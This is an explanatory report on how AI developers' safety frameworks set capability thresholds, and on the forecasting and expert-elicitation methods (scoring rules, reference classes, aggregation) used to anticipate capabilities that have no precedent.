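# Forecasting Unprecedented AI Capabilities and Setting Thresholds for Safety Frameworks

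## What a capability threshold is and where forecasts enter it

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on the protections those models require. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to walk an amateur through making a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger protections or some other action. Developers set most of these thresholds before any model had reached them, so they had to rely on forecasts.

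A forecast is a statement made in advance about whether something will happen, when it will happen or how large it will be. A careful forecaster attaches a probability, a number between 0 and 100 percent that expresses how strongly they expect the event. (If the numbers are good, about one in five of the events that get 20 percent will happen.)

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A threshold lets a developer decide early how to respond to a capability and act only if it appears.

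### One commitment, part by part

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a commitment on biological and chemical weapons. In short, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes the general pattern. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to implement them.

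The "if" half begins with an ability, which OpenAI defines narrowly. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The threat must be a known one. The help must go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with a model than without it. OpenAI labels this level "High". Its higher "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent.

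Nobody can test for the High ability directly. The ideal experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes it, would give determined people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group given everything except the model. Evaluators use stand-ins instead. A fairly close one asks volunteers to do comparable laboratory work on a safer substitute. A looser one has a human expert play the part of a future model over chat. This shows where novices most need advice, and researchers can turn the transcripts into automated questions. The most common stand-in, a set of questions about chemistry or biology, is much cheaper. Answering the questions is much easier than guiding someone through a real project, so a model that answers badly is unlikely to be a dangerous adviser, but good answers don't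 establish that a model is dangerous.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. Where it wants firmer evidence, it orders "deep dives" (probing by human experts, laboratory studies by outside evaluators). It treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better tools or techniques for using it. The measurement shortfall is the amount by which a test understates what a model can do.

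A framework also needs a trigger, the observable result or judgment that activates the commitment. OpenAI uses both. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then weighs the scores with other evidence. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation.

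A developer may set a trigger below the threshold. The safety margin, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a "buffer", is the distance between the trigger and the level of ability that the developer believes to be dangerous. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had such a margin, since it let Anthropic keep its existing protections only while a model remained "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise runs early-warning tests and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold.

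OpenAI acted on a trigger of this kind in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. About three weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

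The "then" half lists the protections. For the High biological level, OpenAI requires security controls, chiefly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it without restrictions). It also requires safeguards against misuse, which must work before anyone outside the company gets access. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring to catch users who get around the refusals, or limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. Staff document how well each measure works, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the measures together are enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

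If the protections are missing, a model at High stays unreleased. At Critical, OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards and security would be adequate, which it had not yet done when it made the promise.

### Where the practice came from

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the company's first version to 17 May 2024. In the same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined them later.

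By December 2025, METR had counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number had more than doubled since the start of the year. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the developer would halt development.

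Developers revise these documents often. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and had reached version 3.4 by July. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's newly approved S.B. 315 and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act all build on the practice by asking developers for a safety framework.

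### Four questions that need a forecast

AI companies have to choose which abilities to list in their frameworks. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can trace a plausible path from the ability to severe harm and can build tests that follow it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Google DeepMind works backwards from the harm, according to a passage of its framework that METR reproduces. It identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it.

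Both procedures require people to imagine an event that has not happened and decide whether future models could contribute to it, so the lists differ. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common entries in METR's comparison. Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. An ability that nobody lists gets no threshold and usually no test. The European code requires its signatories to include at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached.

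An if-then commitment doesn't require a forecast of when a dangerous ability will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that people who expect the ability next year and people who doubt it will ever come can sign the same commitment, because the doubters expect to have to do little more than testing. Forecasts of the date help with preparation, since a developer that expects the ability in a given number of years can work out how many people to assign to security and resistance to misuse, and by when. OpenAI also uses forecasts to decide when to test. If it expects that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it applies its framework to a version partway through development. It also requires extra safeguards for models that have reached Critical or that it expects to reach it.

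Setting a capability threshold requires a forecast of how much harm the ability would cause. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Deciding whether an ability meets that bar means estimating how many people would try to misuse it, how much more often they would succeed with the model's help, and how much harm each success would cause. This estimate also affects how strict the protections should be. For the High biological level, OpenAI expects more frequent attacks of known types by non-state groups, and for the Critical level it considers a new agent that could kill millions.

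The remaining estimate is lead time, the time a developer needs to build and check the protections that a threshold requires. It can be long or unknown. When the Carnegie Endowment's primer appeared in 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse nearly everything else, and there was no guarantee that anyone would find a way by a particular date. The primer quotes Anthropic's finding that several of its teams needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level. OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before a formal finding that it has.

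Lead time and the speed of progress together determine how wide a safety margin has to be. Suppose that the protections take nine months, and that models improve fast enough to get from the trigger to the dangerous level in six. The developer must then stop for three months or carry on unprotected. Call the margin *m*, in points on some test, the speed of progress *r* points a month, and the lead time *L* months. The developer escapes that choice only if *m*/*r* is at least *L*. If the test understates the model's ability by *s* points, the real distance is shorter, and the condition becomes (*m* − *s*)/*r* ≥ *L*. With progress of two points a month, a lead time of nine months and a shortfall of four points, the trigger has to sit at least 22 points below the dangerous level. The developer chooses *m* and has to estimate the other three. (All this supposes that somebody knows which score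 corresponds to danger, which is a judgment of its own.)

### Three kinds of novelty

Forecasts about AI often concern something "unprecedented", and the word covers three rather different situations.

The mildest kind of unprecedented capability is a higher score on a known test. Earlier models have taken the test, so the forecaster has a series of results to extend. One example is forecasting when a model will pass one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology. The score would be new, but people already know what the test measures and roughly how fast scores have been rising.

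An ability that no model has ever shown is harder to forecast, because forecasters have no past successes to extrapolate from. When OpenAI wrote its Critical thresholds in 2025, none of its models had reached that level in any category. A forecaster could look at tests of the component skills, or at how long skilled humans take to do the same work, but would still have to judge how those skills combine. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will then be enough. An ability is no longer unprecedented once a model shows it, as happened when Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

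An effect on the world that has never occurred is the hardest to forecast. OpenAI defines its Critical thresholds by threats "with no ready precedent", and notes that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms that "have never been realized". Such an effect depends on more than the model, so the forecaster also needs a view about people and institutions. A model that could guide a novice to a working weapon might exist for years without an attack, because nobody tried, or because the police or a shortage of materials stopped those who did.

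OpenAI's biological commitment involves all of these. The automated tests produce a score, the threshold concerns what novices can do with the model's help, and the threshold exists because that help might lead to more attacks. A high score suggests more attacks only if we assume that good answers make novices competent and that some of those novices would go on to attack.

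## Judging a forecast when nothing like it has happened before

Most of what researchers know about judging forecasters comes from questions that resolve soon and often, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

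Researchers therefore score each forecast as well, usually with the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)². The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both, and the forecaster's result is the average over all questions.

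Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so stating a higher or lower probability than *q* makes the expected score worse.

Suppose that Maya and Tom each consider ten abilities that no model has yet shown, and forecast whether a model will show each one within a year. Maya gives every ability 10 percent and Tom gives every ability 1 percent. Their average scores depend on whether one of the ten appears or none does:

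| | Brier, one appears | Logarithmic, one appears | Brier, none appears | Logarithmic, none appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (10%) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Tom (1%) | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

If one ability appears, Maya does better on both scores, but only slightly better on the Brier score. Her lead is much larger on the logarithmic score because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Anyone who cares mainly about rare disasters has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

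If none of the ten abilities appears, Tom wins on both. If Maya's 10 percent is exactly right for every ability and the abilities are independent, this will happen 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so Maya will lose about one year in three even though she is the better forecaster.

### What a run of non-events can show

Adding questions helps less than one might hope. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to each of twenty independent events and none occurs. The chance of that result is 36 percent if the true figure is 5 percent (0.95²⁰) and 12 percent if it is 10 percent (0.9²⁰). The result is about three times as likely under the lower figure, which is some evidence for it, but someone who had good grounds for 10 percent needn't abandon it. A true figure of 1 percent would fit the result better than either.

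At the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, ruling out a true rate of 10 percent takes 29 non-events in a row. Ruling out 5 percent takes 59, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299, which is far more than the number of capability thresholds any developer has.

All of this assumes that the events are independent, and in AI they are not. Progress in coding, biology and mathematics depends on the same few companies, chips and training methods, so one advance can bring several abilities at once. Suppose that all twenty events depend on a single breakthrough, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. If it happens, each event has a 50 percent chance, and otherwise none can occur. Each event still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that none occurs is now 90 percent instead of 36. If the breakthrough had a 20 percent chance, each event would have a 10 percent chance, and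 the chance that none occurs would still be 80 percent. Seeing none of the twenty events therefore favours a 5 percent forecast over a 10 percent one by a factor of only about 1.1.

A standard formula gives the loss. If every pair among *n* questions has correlation *ρ*, their average result is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. In the breakthrough example, *ρ* is 0.47, so the average of the twenty questions is only as reliable as that of about two independent ones.

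### Choosing what to compare with

A forecaster with no track record to consult can still ask how often similar things have happened. They use these past cases, called the reference class, to set a starting probability, then adjust it for whatever is special about the current case. Choosing a reference class is difficult because every event belongs to many classes.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent. Suppose no model can do this yet, and a developer wants a starting probability that one will be able to within a year.

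One forecaster thinks that only a leap far ahead of the existing trend could produce the ability, so they check how often technologies have made such leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) studied 38 technological trends and found about one large, clear leap per thousand years of a trend, which gives a probability of about 0.1 percent per year.

Another forecaster counts each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial, which gives seventy trials and no successes. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* trials. It therefore gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4 percent, that the field will produce the ability in the next year.

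Someone else objects that the AI of the 1970s is irrelevant, and counts only the four years since ChatGPT appeared. The same formula then gives 1/6, or 17 percent.

None of these choices is unreasonable, yet the highest answer is about 170 times the lowest. Averaging the three gives the forecaster another choice to defend, since the ordinary mean is 6 percent and the geometric mean is 1.3 percent. Broadening a class adds examples that may have nothing to do with the case, but a class narrow enough to resemble it closely contains very few. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about which data count. The gap matters because a developer that needs nine months to build its protections might reasonably wait at 0.1 percent but would be reckless to wait at 17 percent.

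### How often technologies have jumped

The 0.1 percent figure matters because people often cite the rarity of past jumps as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. For each trend, AI Impacts extended the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages 2,085 years ahead of the trend that ships had set. Ten events in the collection jumped more than a century ahead of a clear trend, and 32 percent of the trends contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts picked trends that people already suspected of jumping, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound.

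*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that bias by starting from fifty technologies on a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had made a big jump, and guessed that about 4 (8 percent) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These figures are one person's judgment after some quick reading. The yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date. It is about 0.1 percent if counted from the first mention of each technology, and about 1 percent if counted from 1750 or the technology's own beginning, whichever is later.

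The causes of the jumps may be more useful than their frequency to someone setting a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how aeroplanes improved for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump, and Grace thinks people tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted it. Many dangerous abilities might arrive this way. A model that can help with nine of the ten steps in a hard project may be of little use to a novice until it can help with the tenth. A forecaster who tracks each step separately has some chance of predicting the change.

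Nuclear weapons would have been much harder to anticipate from trends. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and they relied on recently discovered physics.

Even in mature industries, progress can come in sudden jumps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million records of electronic components. On 29 measures of performance, they looked for episodes in which the best products improved by more than about 26 percent a year, and found that 78 percent of these episodes lasted a single year. They also found, across 204 measures, that adding twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers, did not improve forecasts based on the history of the best products.

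Whether AI belongs with these technologies is debatable. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect smooth progress. If progress needs several problems solved together, the unsolved ones hold it back, and if solutions can stand in for one another, their ups and downs partly cancel. The paper accepts that a large enough paradigm change could make the historical record irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues judged in January 2025 that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare, and that nobody can forecast them by extending past trends.

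### Cost forecasts checked against outcomes

The best tests of technological forecasting concern costs, because long records of them exist. A researcher can take the data available at some past date, make a forecast from it and compare the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six forecasting rules this way on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

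In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based only on the previous five yearly changes in cost.

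In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error *τ* years ahead grows in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, where *m* is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from the error in estimating the trend from limited data, which compounds over time. With five past changes, a typical error ten years out is five times a typical error one year out. The actual errors grew at about this rate, though the squared errors were roughly double what the simple version predicts. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that good years tend to follow good years.

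This result is encouraging because a simple method produced accurate error bars. It is less encouraging for AI, because technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more from year to year. The filter also removed nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, though nobody in 1956 could have known to exclude it.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual costs for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from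 CMCC, a research centre involved in the study.

However, both approaches' central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six energy technologies. The study can't establish that models generally beat experts, because the technologies were exposed to the same policies and markets and so weren't independent tests, and because no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. But it is a good example of correlated error between the two approaches. Agreement between statistical models is also weak reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law gave a forecast that was much too high or too low, Wright's law usually did too.

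Experts can share a large error, as they did about the cost of wind power. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported the expectations of 163 leading specialists. Costs then fell so much faster than predicted that a second survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), put expected costs for 2050 at half the first survey's figure. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

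All 53 of Farmer and Lafond's technologies had a cost history, as did Meng and colleagues' six. The first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb did not, so AI Impacts could only compare them with the ships and chemical explosives that came before. When earlier models have been raising a test score for years, a forecaster can extend the trend with some idea of the likely error, as with the price of solar panels. An ability that no model has shown is more like the telegraph, with no trend to extend. CMCC observes that experts are often the only source for emerging technologies, but *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a study of how quickly geothermal costs might fall, notes that experts have forecast the costs of such technologies especially badly.

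### From next year to the next decade

People who forecast well over one year may not forecast well over ten, because a one-year test can miss the factor that decides a ten-year question. There is still some reason to ask them, since the same people have done well on elections, epidemics and economic output, which suggests a skill that carries over between subjects. The next section covers how they have done on AI.

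Suppose one forecaster expects the cost of a technology to fall by 10 percent a year and another expects 18 percent. Suppose also that random shocks move the cost by about 15 percent in a typical year, as they did for solar panels in Farmer and Lafond's data. After one year, the two forecasts differ by less than a typical shock, so either forecaster may score better by luck. After ten years, the first forecast puts the cost at about 35 percent of its starting level and the second at about 14 percent.

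Trends can also break. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching payloads into space has followed Wright's law almost perfectly, but a statistical test suggests that progress sped up after 2010. A forecaster's good record before then would not have shown whether they would predict the change.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They still think better forecasts over one to five years would be valuable. That period may cover much of the planning that matters for AI developers, but the shorter horizon doesn't make an unprecedented capability any less novel.

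### Partial remedies

One remedy is to ask experts about something they can judge now. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked specialists how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that type. For two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Someone forecasting AI capabilities could likewise ask specialists which steps of a task a model can already do. But Sievert and colleagues had decades of cost data linking the type of technology to its later progress. Nobody has a comparable record linking partial skills in a model to a dangerous ability, so a forecaster would have to guess that link.

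Another remedy, reciprocal scoring, doesn't require knowing the outcome. The organiser divides proven forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and try to forecast accurately, their best way to predict its median is to do the same.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, the second (reciprocal scoring) competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and the third was entered in a prize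 lottery. On a standardised measure of error in central estimates, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. For whole probability distributions, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery.

Karger and colleagues then tried their method on questions that can never resolve. Two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then as if the government had immediately adopted one of thirteen policies or packages of policies. The word "immediately" matters because forecasters asked only how many people will die given a mask mandate may give a higher number, even if they believe that masks save lives, since mandates are more likely in a bad epidemic. The researchers report that the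 teams converged on recommendations that held up in hindsight. No one can check the individual estimates, because we can't observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

The method can go wrong in several ways. Forecasters could all submit the same lazy guess and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that copying a lazy guess no longer pays if everyone knows at least one participant will do the work and expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, though anonymity makes this harder.

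A forecaster with private information also has a reason to leave it out of the forecast, because the other team won't have it. The proposed solution is to use large teams. If each of fifty opponents has a 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. This works for an obscure article but much less well for the results of an unreleased AI model, which may be the most useful evidence. If each opponent has a one in a thousand chance of learning those results, there is a 95 percent chance that all fifty will miss them, and a forecaster who knows them does best to ignore them.

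Shared error is a harder problem. Karger and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that each forecaster's private estimate is centred on the truth, *θ*. If the whole field is off by *b*, the estimates centre on *θ* + *b*, and so does the forecast that wins the prize. Their experiment couldn't reveal much about shared error because it asked about things like the weather and oil prices, which people have plenty of experience with. If someone had paid the wind specialists of 2015 to predict one another's answers, the specialists could have collected the money and still missed the fall in costs.

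## Asking experts and skilled forecasters

When an ability has no trend to extend, forecasters must rely mostly on judgment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. In its full form, an organiser chooses a panel, writes a question, collects estimates, lets the panelists read one another's reasons, collects a second round of estimates, and combines them. Many AI surveys leave out the exchange of reasons and the second round.

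### Choosing the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with a new survey about once a month. The researchers wanted experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, using sources such as citation counts and contributions to leading models (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Of the experts recruited, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

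People who accept an invitation may think differently from people who ignore it. Only 14 percent of those invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 28 percent of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs made up 18 percent of the invited group but only 8 percent of respondents. The organisers corrected for this by weighting some answers more heavily, and the main results hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But reweighting only makes the lab employees who responded count for more. It can't show what their colleagues would have said, and lab employees are the people most likely to have seen an unreleased model.

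The mix of professions seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, and few of these were statistically significant.

Effort is another limit. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules. The median expert still spent only 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes a question. Superforecasters spent about twice as long. (The timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page, so the true figures are probably higher.)

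### Wording the question

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if the question has clear resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the questions that are easiest to resolve are often not the ones that matter most for policy. For example, it is much harder to determine whether a model could help a novice build a weapon than to check its score on a public test.

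Some organisers avoid this problem by naming a judge. For example, one question in a 2022 tournament resolves based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This gives the question a definite answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as progress in AI.

Wording can change forecasts by decades. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The survey's designers regarded the two questions as equivalent, but Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the median answer was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

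That 77-year gap is much larger than the changes that real progress has produced in the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Wording is unlikely to explain the change, because the questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But anyone comparing two different surveys could easily mistake a difference in phrasing for a change of opinion.

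LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario was closest to reality. On average, experts answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario. The first version of the report presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but critics on an online forum pointed out that the panel had not given that probability.

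Suppose Ana is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid". Ben thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. If both report the share they expect on average, both write 23. Someone deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress needs to know whether the panel's views are closer to Ana's or Ben's, but can't tell from these answers. The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23 percent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

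In spring 2026, LEAP avoided this problem by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Even these results are easy to misread, because the median year is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that agreement comes. A forecaster who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 percent (half of 80), and would not reach 50 percent until some years later.

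The institute's summaries have drawn other complaints. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that a blog post about an earlier wave had left out nuance in the full report. (Good Judgment has an interest in the matter, because it supplies the superforecasters and the survey asked when AI would outperform them.)

### Two rounds of estimates

Panelists should give their first estimates separately. A group's combined estimate tends to be more accurate than most of its members' estimates because individual errors partly cancel, but they cancel less if everyone has already heard a prominent expert's estimate.

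For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity such as a test score, LEAP usually asks them for three values that the result has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The spread of these values shows how unsure each panelist is, which a single best guess would not.

The panelists then explain their forecasts to each other. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and two experts each find a different, independent piece of evidence. Each piece is four times as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it isn't, so each expert says 80 percent. Someone with both pieces would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 80 percent, but the experts can reach 94 percent by telling each other what they found and estimating again.

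From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was built around this exchange. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

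LEAP spreads the process over a longer period. Panelists write down their reasons, with prizes for the best ones, and can compare their forecasts with the group's once the institute publishes them. LEAP repeats some questions in later waves.

### Combining the estimates

The simplest way to combine probabilities is to take the mean or the median. Another method is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* panelists together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back to a probability.

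Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a model will reach a capability threshold before the developer's protections are ready. The table shows what each method gives for four possible sets of answers.

| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 70% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.6% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.6% | 2% | 1.1% |
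| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 80% | 18.6% | 2% | 3.8% |

The choice of method barely matters when the estimates are near 50 percent, but when most of them are small, the mean can be several times as high as the results of the other methods. Given the same five experts' estimates, a developer that had decided to start work once the chance passed 5 percent would start if it used the mean and wait if it used the median.

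Each method has a weakness when some forecasts are extreme. The mean depends heavily on the highest forecast. The geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest, and in the third row it falls by more than half because one person wrote one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, a distinction few people can make reliably. The median ignores both extremes, which is useful if the person at 80 percent is careless or trying to make a point, but dangerous if they are the only one who has seen the new model.

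I wouldn't call any of these correct in general.

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five is right but can't tell which. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, which have done well across many kinds of questions. They use means for the progress scenarios because the medians of several options may not add up to 100 percent.

A single combined number also hides how much the panel disagrees. The median expert on LEAP expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. Pooling every expert's probability distribution gives a combined distribution whose middle half runs from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. About half of that spread comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

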